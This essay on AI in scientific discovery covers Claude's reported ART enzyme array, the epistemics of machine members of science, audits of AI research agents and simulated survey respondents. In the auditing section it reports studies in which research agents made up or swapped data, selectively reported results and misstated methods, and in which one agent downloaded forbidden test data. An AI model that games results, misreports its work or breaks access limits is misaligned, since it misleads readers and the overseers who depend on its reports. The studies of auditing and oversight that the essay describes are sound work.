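In *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang Mengran (2026) writes that Anthropic itself credits Claude only with searching the data, screening candidates and organising hypotheses. Human scientists did the laboratory work, testing whether the array is active and finding that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs.

The other evidence comes from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA. Recul describes the infection experiment as Anthropic's own, but Constantin traces the figure to already published data. If Constantin is right, this is the more independent evidence, because Claude's claim could not have influenced the people who collected the data.

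None of this shows what ART does. Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes. A laboratory could purify the enzyme, supply the RNAs and look for newly made DNA, or delete the partner gene from a phage and see whether infection changes. The number of repeats should also be measured again, because many sequencing machines read only about 150 letters at a time, and the software that joins the fragments can miscount the copies of a longer repeat.

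No outside laboratory has reported a test of ART. Anthropic's scientists posted the preprint on bioRxiv on 11 October, without peer review, and Anthropic's announcement, as modified on 28 October, still describes ART's function as unknown. In an earlier Anthropic project, Claude designed small proteins to bind to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, independently made and tested those designs. The evidence for ART would be much stronger if an outside laboratory tested it too.

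### Who saw it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, relied heavily on Claude during doctoral research and kept drafts of the dissertation on a private account. Mestre told CNN that this unpublished work describes the same patterns and is "essentially the same finding." According to Recul, Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, but suspects that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's account implies. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic denies learning from Mestre's conversations, and that Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway.

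Outsiders cannot yet compare the two sets of results, because Mestre's are unpublished. The dispute also affects the strength of the evidence, because the matching results support each other only if Mestre's drafts did not influence the model. Whatever the answer, anyone with the sequences can check whether the repeats exist.

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" for another reason. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports this. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported the odd repeats in the bacterium *E. coli* in 1987, but experiments did not show that such repeats help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, nevertheless called the ART work "genuinely intriguing" and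 worth following up.

### The argument for machine members

Neither Merton's organized skepticism nor Longino's four conditions for effective criticism mention biology. One might conclude that anything able to propose, criticise and test claims is a member of the scientific community, and that excluding it because it is a machine is prejudice.

The computer scientist Ross King has spent decades building systems that might qualify. In 2009 King and colleagues described Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied yeast. Adam's software proposed which genes might encode enzymes whose genes were missing from its database. It then chose experiments, ran them with laboratory robots, and used the results to plan more. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. King's team confirmed some of the conclusions by hand. But for six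 of the 20 hypotheses, the literature already contained strong evidence that Adam's incomplete database lacked. The A-Lab's searches went wrong in a similar way fourteen years later.

King has also promoted the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed. Its goal is to develop an AI system by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize largely on its own.

Newer systems divide the work among several agents. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* describes the Virtual Lab, a team of AI "scientists" from a study led by Kyle Swanson, a doctoral student at Stanford. One agent runs meetings of specialist agents, and another acts as their critic. The agents planned the design of small antibodies against new variants of the COVID-19 virus, and people then made and tested the antibodies.

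Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse described an AI system called Robin in *Nature* in May 2026. Two of its agents search the literature, and a third analyses laboratory data and proposes the next experiment. Robin suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People did the laboratory work. Researchers call this kind of system a closed loop because each round of results determines the next round of hypotheses. As at the A-Lab, people need the raw readings to check such a system's conclusions.

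These examples make a good case for listening to machines. If an agent points out that an X-ray pattern lacks a peak, the peak is missing no matter who noticed it. But an editor can act on such a remark without treating its source as a colleague, just as journals act on anonymous tips. Members of a community have the further power to confirm a result by agreeing with it, and the power to help decide what counts as an error. The argument from ability does not establish that a machine should have either power.

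### Collins on language and data

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among the physicists searching for gravitational waves, argues that scientists make knowledge collectively. The members of a field invent its language as they work and agree on what counts as data. Much of this happens in conversation, long before anyone writes it down, and newcomers learn it by spending time with members. A language model learns mainly from the texts the community produces.

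Collins and Simon Thorne illustrate this with a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, who had pioneered the search for gravitational waves, and Bernadette Radak. It reported that signals in Weber's detectors coincided with bursts of gamma rays from space. The paper had equations and data and appeared in a refereed journal, but specialists ignored it because they had lost confidence in Weber's methods years earlier and knew from talking to one another that nobody took the new claim seriously. Someone who had only the published paper would have struggled to tell that it was outside the mainstream.

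In earlier cases, too, people had to decide what counts as a good result. Meteorologists at ECMWF accepted a slightly worse average error in exchange for more realistic weather maps, and chemists disagreed over whether a disordered crystal was a successful synthesis. With ART, biologists are arguing about whether a pattern without a known function is a discovery. More computing would not settle these questions, because they are about what researchers want from their results.

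Mestre's complaint partly supports Collins. The agent searched the literature before filing its report, but the dissertation was unpublished, and a specialist who talked to the Copenhagen group might have known about it. But the senior biologists on Anthropic's team apparently didn't know about it either.

People could also change agents' access to conversation. A laboratory could record its meetings and give the transcripts to its agents, which might then learn the field's unwritten standards. Collins could reply that learning a standard is different from having a say in it. That seems right, but it makes membership depend partly on whose say people choose to accept, and they could later choose differently.

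### Answering for a claim, and checking it independently

Heidari and Mohseni, whose wider framework is about how humans understand and direct science, give two reasons that depend less on conversation. The first is that a member of the community must be able to answer for a claim. The second is that a check must be independent of the system it checks.

The ART preprint illustrates the first. Its title credits autonomous agents, but six people are listed as its authors. When Mestre objected, reporters went to the company, and nobody would have accepted a reply from one of the 949 sessions as settling the matter. Human authorship does not guarantee an answer. According to Recul, Anthropic did not respond to CNN's emailed request for comment, but readers know who failed to answer and can hold it against them.

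Independence matters more for finding errors. Yoon and colleagues used the Claude model Mythos 5, and they attribute its detection of the repeats to particular internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. The reviewing agents ran the same model, so they probably share its strengths and blind spots.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors. If five reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that all of them miss a given one is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and that 10 per cent of errors are of a kind the model never notices. Each copy misses one in nine of the other errors at random, so it still misses 20 per cent overall:

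0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2

The chance that all five copies miss an error is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.1,

or about 1 in 10. Five copies are roughly 300 times more likely to let an error through than five independent reviewers, although each copy is just as good as each of the others. Even a thousand copies would still miss about one error in ten.

Using models from different companies as reviewers only partly helps. In a 2025 study of correlated errors, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. People share blind spots too, as the A-Lab's reviewers showed when they approved its claims of novelty. Anthropic's bench scientists do not have Claude's training, but like the company they have an interest in a good result. The best reviewer for ART is therefore a biologist at another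 institution, preferably one with no stake in whether Claude was first.

On this view, "human" partly means independent of the system being tested and able to answer for a judgment. People in other laboratories are now by far the most likely to meet both requirements. If an AI system ever met them, it could reasonably check the claims of other systems, though people would still have to accept that it has a say in what counts as an error.

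### What a community can observe

The criterion also relies on observation, and what people can observe may depend on who counts as "people". The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this issue in *The Scientific Image* (1980), which defends constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons need only believe what it implies about things people can observe, and may remain agnostic about the electrons.

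This requires a boundary between the observable and the unobservable, which van Fraassen bases on the abilities of the human body. Something is observable if people would perceive it unaided in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut who went there could see them. A particle in a cloud chamber is not, although people can see its trail of droplets. A skyscraper would not count as portable just because a giant could carry it, and in the same way, an object does not count as observable just because some other creature could perceive it.

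The philosopher Paul Churchland challenged this with an imaginary race of humanoids, each born with a living electron microscope over the left eye. Viruses and strands of DNA would be observable to them. Van Fraassen replied in 1985 that "observable" means observable to us, and that "us" refers to an epistemic community, which can change. Until people admit the humanoids to their community, people can study them like instruments, by comparing the humanoids' reports with what people can observe. If people admit them, the community can observe whatever the humanoids can see.

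The criterion counts more as observation than van Fraassen does, since it accepts readings from instruments. His point about communities still creates a difficulty. If biologists admitted Claude to their community, what it sees "by eye" would be among the community's observations, and its sighting of a pattern could confirm its own claim that the pattern exists. The criterion's second condition would then no longer protect against Claude's mistakes. A community can still admit whomever it likes, provided that no member's claim rests only on that member's own observations. Scientists already apply this rule to one another when they ask for replication.

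ART is not a very difficult case for the boundary, because anyone can check the pattern Claude noticed, even though most people had not looked for it. Although no one can see a strand of DNA, anyone can read the letters that a sequencing machine prints. An array of 3 to 21 units, each about 200 letters long, has roughly 600 to 4,200 letters. That fits on a page or two, and a patient reader could mark the repeats with a pencil.

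### Instruments that detect what no person can

Some AI systems do find things that people cannot perceive. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs revealed a patient's sex, and could not see the difference. But they could easily check the network's answers, because the patients' records listed their sex.

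Where no such record exists, investigators can plant a signal. In September 2010 a small team secretly moved the mirrors of the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors in the United States to imitate a passing wave. Their colleagues found the signal and analysed it for six months before learning that it was a test. The exercise showed that the detectors and the analysis could pick up a gravitational wave, which no person can feel. A laboratory could test an AI-run instrument in the same way, as long as the people who plant the signal keep it secret from the system.

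A planted signal tests only for things that somebody has already imagined. It is harder to find out what an AI-run instrument throws away. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the CMS experiment has used a neural network since 2024 to help choose which proton collisions to record. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and the detector permanently discards nearly all the data. It also keeps a small random sample regardless of the network's output, so physicists can examine the kinds of event the network would have rejected. But a rare event will probably be missing from that sample, and nobody can recover an event once it has been discarded.

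The hardest case would be an AI-run detector that reports a signal no person can perceive, no other instrument registers and no planted test signal can imitate. Investigators could not tell a discovery from a fault. They could keep the report as a hypothesis and build another detector, preferably one that works on a different principle and does not use the same model to interpret its readings. Physicists faced much the same problem in 1969, when Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves. Several groups built their own detectors and found nothing, and by the late 1970s few physicists still believed the claim.

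## Whether people can find the errors of AI research agents

The Claude agents that noticed ART left a DNA sequence that anyone can inspect. Many other AI research agents work entirely on computers. They take a question, write and run code on existing data, and produce a paper. Anyone checking the work has the paper and, if someone saved it, the trace, a record of the agent's code, data, prompts and intermediate results. Several experiments since 2025 have measured how many errors people and AI auditors find with and without a trace.

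### From a question to a paper

An AI research agent is one or more language models connected to tools such as a search engine and a computer that runs code. A person supplies a topic and often a dataset. The agent then proposes a hypothesis, searches the literature, writes the code, runs the experiments, draws the figures and drafts the text. Some agents also review and revise their own drafts. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a paper at as little as $15 and describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

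Errors can enter at every step. Code may run without crashing but carry out the wrong method, and fluent text may claim more than the results support. Later steps usually use the output of earlier ones without checking it, so a mistake in preparing the data can affect every later table and sentence. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to take an idea to publication with as little human help as possible. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. Recurring faults included drifting from the planned method when it became difficult and declaring success despite obvious failure.

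Another kind of error comes from choosing among results. The AI Scientist v2, an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, explores a branching tree of experiments, and a language model picks the branch to develop or report. Readers of the resulting paper see only the chosen branch, so much depends on how well the model picks. The first version of the system came with a benchmark of 500 conference papers, on which anyone could compare the model's scores with those of human referees. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) reports that the second version dropped this benchmark. The paper catalogues 139 public software projects for AI research, of which 33 relied on a language model to accept or reject results, 48 on a fixed program and 19 on both. The other 39 used neither, though some of those are lists or libraries rather than working agents.

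### Faults that a finished paper hides

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy datasets to test a method on, letting test answers leak into training, choosing a measure of success that makes the results look better, and running many experiments but reporting only the best.

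The team invented a task so that the agents could not have seen the answers in training. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether it was accepted. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The agents had to develop a program that learned the rule from examples.

To test for leakage, the team secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the answers in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80 or 70 per cent. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 per cent. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up new data, rather than looking at the test answers, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention this. Undark (2026) reports that some papers said the analysis used the original dataset. A reader who did not know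 about the reversed answers would have had no reason to doubt a perfect score.

In the test of selective reporting, Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate studies, ranked by their results on the development data. They swapped the final test scores so that the worst candidate had the best one. Researchers are supposed to use a test score only once, at the end, because picking the highest of many scores inflates the result, as picking the best of 20 medical outcomes does. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in 200 trials before the swap, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

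The two systems chose datasets poorly in different ways. When Luo and colleagues listed the best earlier score on each of 20 datasets, The AI Scientist v2 took 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest group, compared with 18 per cent when it saw no scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The team found no sign that either system deliberately chose flattering measures, though both chose arbitrarily among those available.

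They then asked a separate AI model to audit finished projects for each fault. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code. Leakage and misuse of measures were too rare in the real runs to test, so the team had inserted many of those cases by hand.

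An accuracy of 74 per cent would still leave people with a lot of work. With the trace, the auditor caught 78 per cent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers contained a fault, the auditor would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than one in four of its warnings would be right. It would also clear about 22 faulty papers. Newer models do better than the one Luo and colleagues used, but the same arithmetic applies to any auditor when faults are uncommon.

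### Finding a number in a trace

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested stronger auditors on a different task. They took 50 claims from each of three AI systems that had all worked on classifying stars whose brightness varies: their own system, DiscoveryAgent; a rival system, Kosmos; and a general coding agent. They altered 25 of each system's claims to make the results look better, then asked AI auditors to find the altered claims by consulting the trace.

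Queen and colleagues scored the auditors by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were altered with the share of altered claims that were flagged. If 25 claims were altered, an auditor that flags 25 and is right about 24 scores 0.96. The best auditors averaged 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trace and did worse on the other two. Without the traces, the same auditors scored between 0.14 and 0.32.

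Auditors can miss an error even when the trace contains the evidence for it. Kosmos had confused two rare kinds of star in 43 per cent of cases, but the altered report gave the figure as 34 per cent. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct figure was buried in a notebook's output instead of the main results table. In the coding agent's report, Queen and colleagues had deleted a warning that the same data had been used to both choose and evaluate the model. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

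The test somewhat favours DiscoveryAgent, because its makers designed both the test and the trace. The test also covers only one kind of error. Queen and colleagues changed the reports but not the traces, so an auditor could succeed by finding a mismatch. If an agent uses the wrong data and reports the result faithfully, the report and the trace agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

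DiscoveryAgent made an error of that kind while developing a program to predict the effects of protein mutations. It downloaded the test data, which its instructions forbade. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round of work in which it happened. The team restored the project to its state at the end of round 5, blocked access to the relevant sites, and reran everything from round 6. Few human laboratories could undo a mistake so completely, because few keep a copy of the whole project at each stage.

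Queen and colleagues also gave eight human reviewers an hour each to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the trace and an AI audit agent they could question about it. The first group found one planted error in total, while the second averaged 3.5 per reviewer. Eight people are too few to measure the size of the benefit, but a reviewer with only an hour and a large body of unfamiliar code evidently has little chance of finding the errors. Of the 33 problems the second group reported, 14 matched a planted error. The rest could be unplanted faults or false alarms.

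### Stopping errors before publication

People can also intervene while an agent is working. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two ways of using the same language model for social science. In one, AI agents did everything from the question to the draft. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the argument for treating a correlation as causal, and the decision to publish. Each arrangement produced 25 studies from each of four datasets, and three experts evaluated the results.

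The experts found a critical failure in 72 per cent of the unsupervised studies and 16 per cent of the supervised ones. Invented references or other fabricated content were the main fault in 21 of the unsupervised failures and 3 of the supervised ones. The difference in failure rates was largest for studies of a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where 88 per cent of the unsupervised studies failed. Zhu and colleagues think the model's training data contained little about this register, and a search of the medical literature found only two papers that mentioned it.

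In these figures, a study that a person stopped counts as a success. In one run, the agents tried to find out whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation by comparing insured rural people with people in cities. The method assumes that inflammation would have followed parallel trends in the two groups without the scheme, but data from earlier years showed that the trends already differed. The AI reviewers at first played this down, but the person at the final review refused to approve the paper.

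Counting such a case as a success is reasonable if the aim is to keep false claims out of journals, but it makes the success rate a weaker measure of how often the agents get things right. Although only 16 per cent of the supervised studies counted as failures, 35 per cent made an argument for cause and effect that was not credible, so at least that many had a serious weakness. By that measure, supervision roughly halved the problem.

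A smaller experiment, with 20 studies in each group, was meant to separate the effect of the people from the effect of the fixed programs. The percentages are failure rates.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and estimates | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code for data and estimates | 45% | 70% |

Across both kinds of code, 13 of 40 studies failed with human approval and 21 of 40 without it. Across both approval conditions, 11 of 40 failed with fixed programs and 23 of 40 with AI-written code. A test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07 for human approval and 0.007 for the fixed programs. Despite the paper's title, its evidence for the programs is stronger than its evidence for human attention. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at each gate, so a journal or laboratory cannot use the experiment to estimate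 how much skilled time it would need.

### Recomputing published results

AI agents can also check people's published work. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent recompute the results of 20 papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry. Unlike in a replication with new data, an error in the registry would affect both the original and the recomputed results. The researchers divided the papers into 2,190 claims and counted a number as reproduced if the agent's result was within 5 per cent of it.

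The agent reproduced 77.4 per cent of the claims, came close on another 3.5 per cent, and failed on the remaining 420. Liu and colleagues attribute 251 of these failures to the data, which in most cases were no longer available. Detroit, for instance, dropped out of the registry's April 2022 release, so nobody can now rebuild some of the patient groups used in earlier studies. Another 47 failures occurred because the papers did not describe the analysis fully enough, and only 48 came from the agent's own mistakes.

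A second part of the study tested whether reasonable changes to an analysis would overturn its conclusion. Six AI analysts, built on four language models, varied choices such as which patients to include. They flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings as possibly fragile. One of the paper's authors, a medical expert, examined ten of these in depth. Nine turned out not to be serious problems, and the tenth needed more study.

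One of the nine concerned survival after bone cancer. An AI analyst replaced the registry's own category for these tumours with a list of codes, which added 3,974 records and reversed the paper's conclusion. The expert, who knew the registry's manuals, thought the original category was more defensible because the extra records changed which disease the study was about. Outside chemists needed similar background knowledge to recognise the A-Lab's supposedly new compounds.

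False alarms on this scale could use up the time that the AI analysts are meant to save. According to Liu and colleagues, about 25,000 papers have used the registry as their main source. If all of them produced warnings at the same rate as these 20, there would be nearly 70,000 flagged findings, and an expert who examined ten a week would need more than 130 years to get through them. No one knows how many fragile findings the analysts missed, because there is no list of right answers to compare with theirs.

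### Records by default and tiered review

The automatic record that Mo wants for an agent's work should include the exact model version, the prompts and the random seeds, because companies change their models without notice and the same prompt can produce different results. It should also link each conclusion to the analysis and data behind it, so that when someone corrects a dataset, the software flags everything that depends on it.

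The experiments support this, especially the links. Auditors without a trace did little better than chance in one study and badly in the other, while auditors with a disorganised trace missed numbers that were in it. A journal that only asked for all the logs might receive a million lines that nobody could use. When Mo wrote, no major journal required authors to submit traces. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require them for AI-generated work.

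A log of the files an agent opened and the commands it ran is good evidence if separate software captured it, but an agent's own account of why it did something is weaker. Records also have drawbacks. They may contain patients' data or unpublished ideas, and Mo acknowledges that small laboratories could struggle to pay for the systems that keep them.

Mo proposes three levels of review. Programs would check every paper for consistency and simple statistical errors. People would inspect the papers that the programs flagged, along with a random sample of the rest, and would fully review high-stakes claims. The random sample is easy to neglect. In the earlier example, the AI auditor cleared 652 of 1,000 papers, and 22 of those were faulty. Reviewers who read only the flagged papers would miss all 22, whereas a random sample of 100 cleared papers would contain about three of them.

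Mo would also allow lighter supervision for agents with a good record in a field. That is sensible for familiar work, but the AI weather models trained without strong storms also had good records. An agent that moves to an unfamiliar dataset should probably return to closer supervision.

A correction must then reach everywhere the error has spread. In *TRACE*, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) adapt five rules for research teams from software engineering practices. Under one rule, a detected error stays on an open list until someone has confirmed that the fix worked throughout the project. Another separates producing work from accepting it, and work stays visibly marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it. This lets people set the pace but leaves much of the agents' output waiting. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used the rules in their own projects but have not yet tested whether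 the rules improve research.

### How fast the gap is growing

Mo's estimate that the gap between output and checking could grow 250- to 30,000-fold in five years is based on doubling times. Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(60/*d*) in 60 months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.6 | about 380-fold |
| 4 months | 15 | about 33,000-fold |
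| 3.6 months | 16.7 | about 100,000-fold |

Mo rounded 8.6 doublings down to 8, which gives the lower figure of about 250. The last row uses the doubling time that METR, which made the measurements, reported in November 2026. That doubling time means growth of about tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same pace in earlier METR data but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

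*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate the time horizon, which is the quantity that doubles. They time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how an AI model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert four hours.

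A model's time horizon measures how long a task it can complete, not how many tasks people give it. A hundred-thousandfold increase would turn a horizon of one hour into about 50 years of full-time work. An agent with that horizon might work on a single ambitious study, which could contain only a few claims. A laboratory could also run a million copies of a model with a one-hour horizon, which would greatly increase the number of claims without changing the horizon. The price of running agents and the rewards for publishing affect the number of claims more directly.

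The time needed for checking does not follow the horizon either. A new battery may take a year to develop but a week to test, while a short statistical analysis may take longer to check than to run. Many of METR's tasks also involve software with answers that are easy to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may have been slower on tasks where correctness is harder to verify, which are the ones that would burden human checkers most. METR also had to add longer tasks to its tests because the original ones mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Extrapolating to decades of work goes far beyond any task that anyone has timed.

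### More papers for the same referees

Counts of papers give smaller, more believable figures. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite cite a 2026 study in which Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues examined 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. After the release of ChatGPT, submissions rose by 42 per cent and the measured quality of the writing fell. Papers with signs of AI writing accounted for nearly all of both changes.

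Open health data make it particularly easy to produce papers in bulk. In 2025, Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues at the University of Surrey examined papers based on NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health, that followed a simple formula in which one factor, such as a blood measurement, predicts one disease. Journals published about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The team could not show how many of the authors had used AI, though the timing suggests that many did. When the team allowed for the number of comparisons in a set of 28 papers about depression, only about half of the associations remained statistically significant.

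Each of these papers may report its own calculation correctly. A referee who reads one paper cannot see the error, because it lies in the hundreds of other pairs of factors and diseases that somebody could have tried, or did try and left out. Suchak and colleagues found it because they chose to examine the papers as a group.

Referees were already short of time. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, notes that their rates of accepting and completing reviews had fallen below 50 per cent by 2016, well before language models could write a paper. Hogg worries that astrophysics papers may arrive faster than anyone can read them. An increase of 42 per cent is far smaller than Mo's estimate, but it will strain journals that already have trouble finding two willing referees.

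### Whether AI should do the checking

Fairly strong evidence supports letting AI do the checking if people are slow, scarce and bad at finding errors. Four human reviewers with a paper and its code found one planted error between them, while the best AI auditors with a well-organised trace found nearly all the planted errors in their test. The tests differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. AI auditors also do not tire, and a journal could run one on every submission.

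Lee accepts that automated tools are needed but warns that people may misinterpret their scores, through a mistake that philosophers call inference by false ascent. Someone designs a measure for a narrow purpose, others redescribe it in grander terms, and people then use it for purposes it does not suit. The journal impact factor, for example, began as an aid for librarians deciding which journals to buy. People came to treat it as a measure of "scientific impact", and eventually used it to judge individual papers and their authors.

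Lee's main example is a 2020 program by Yang Yang and colleagues that predicts from a paper's text and statistics whether its result will replicate. On 317 studies, versions of the program were right 65 to 78 per cent of the time, while estimates for surveys and betting markets among researchers were nearer 50 per cent. The developers trained it on 96 of the psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to repeat, and counted a study as replicated if the team that repeated it said so. By that standard 39 per cent replicated, but 68 per cent showed a significant effect in the original direction when the data from the original study and the repeat were pooled.

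The two standards measure different things. A small repeat of a study may find an effect of the same size as the original but have too few participants for statistical significance. The team may well report a failure, even though the new data make the effect more likely to be real. A program trained on such verdicts can predict what replication teams will report. Its developers recommended using it to judge how much confidence a finding deserves, but a government agency that did so when choosing a policy could be misled.

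The same could easily happen to the auditors' scores. An F1 of 0.965 in Queen and colleagues' experiment measures how well an auditor notices that a report differs from its trace. A journal might put a badge on papers that pass the audit, and readers might think the badge means the results are true. Lee recommends that scientists argue openly about what each tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose, much as Longino wants them to criticise one another's claims. Such debate is harder with commercial models, since outsiders cannot inspect or change them.

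### When one AI's check of another is independent

Copies of one model miss many of the same errors, so adding more of them to a review helps little. Using a different model is an improvement, but the check is not independent if the auditor sees only what the first system included in its report. The auditors without traces missed most of the altered claims, even though they used capable models.

The auditor's verdict also needs an independent check. In Liu and colleagues' study, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the findings, was one of the analysts that looked for weaknesses, and scored the seriousness of all the analysts' results. If Sol makes an error about some feature of the registry, that error could go uncorrected through all three stages. The only outside check came from the medical expert, who reviewed ten cases.

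Disagreement between models does not prove that they are usefully independent. Of the 55 findings that the AI analysts flagged, 41 were each flagged by only one analyst. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the analysts complement one another. It could equally mean that each produces its own false alarms, and the expert's verdict on the ten cases supports that reading.

Independence also affects how well people can estimate the errors that remain. Suppose one auditor finds 40 real errors in a set of papers, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of what the first did, so if they work independently, it probably found about half of all the errors, and the total is about

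40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 50 different errors, so an estimated 10 remain. But the calculation leaves out any kind of error that neither auditor can detect, so the true total might be 60 or 600. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, fear that reliance on AI will narrow the range of methods and viewpoints in science and leave it more vulnerable to errors. A narrower range among auditors would also make the calculation underestimate how many errors remain.

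Queen and colleagues planted errors, a method that shows what share of errors of known kinds an auditor catches. The best safeguard for any particular warning is for the auditor to point to something a person can check. If it reports that the true confusion rate is 43 per cent, anyone can open the notebook or rerun the code, whichever model gave the warning. In the same study, an audit agent told one participant that the paper contained a statistical error, but withdrew the objection when the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can sometimes settle such a dispute without anyone's judgment.

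Rerunning the code cannot reveal that the data were wrong. If a hospital's cancer registry lists the wrong stage for some patients, every AI analyst that uses it will get the same wrong answer, however different the models are. To find that error, somebody has to compare the registry's entries for a sample of patients with the original scans and pathology slides.

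## Simulated survey respondents in place of observed people

In a simulated survey, a language model supplies the data, whereas an AI agent that analyses a cancer registry, however badly, works with data from patients. Researchers describe a person to the model, ask how that person would answer, and analyse many such answers as if people had given them. This is far cheaper and faster than interviewing people. But the AI system under test determines every answer, so by the criterion's definition even an accurate simulated answer is a prediction, not an observation.

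### How to simulate a respondent

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A program starts a session with a language model, gives it a persona with details such as age, education and income, asks a question and stores the reply. It repeats this with other personas until it has a "silicon sample". To simulate an experiment, it shows different texts to different groups of personas and compares their average answers.

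A digital twin is a more detailed persona that researchers build from one real person's interviews or earlier survey answers. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of 1,052 Americans, as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) recounts. The twins reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a later set of more than 2,000 twins that were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent as accurate as people were when repeating their own answers. It warns that such tests used well-known surveys, which may have been in the models' training data.

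### Average effects

The best evidence for simulation concerns average effects in experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-4 to simulate 70 nationally representative American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. *AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study with slightly fewer participants, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters, and their accuracy stayed high for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have memorised.

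A high correlation shows that the model can tell larger effects from smaller ones, but not that it gets their sizes right. A model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models do tend to overestimate effects. It also cites Ziyan Cui and colleagues' 2025 study of 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but gave significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant among people.

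### Spread and subgroups

Simulated people vary less than real people do. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compares language models with shoppers in an unpublished 2010 experiment on Korean instant noodles. The models reproduced the average preferences under 12 promotions reasonably well, but not how much the number of packets varied between shoppers.

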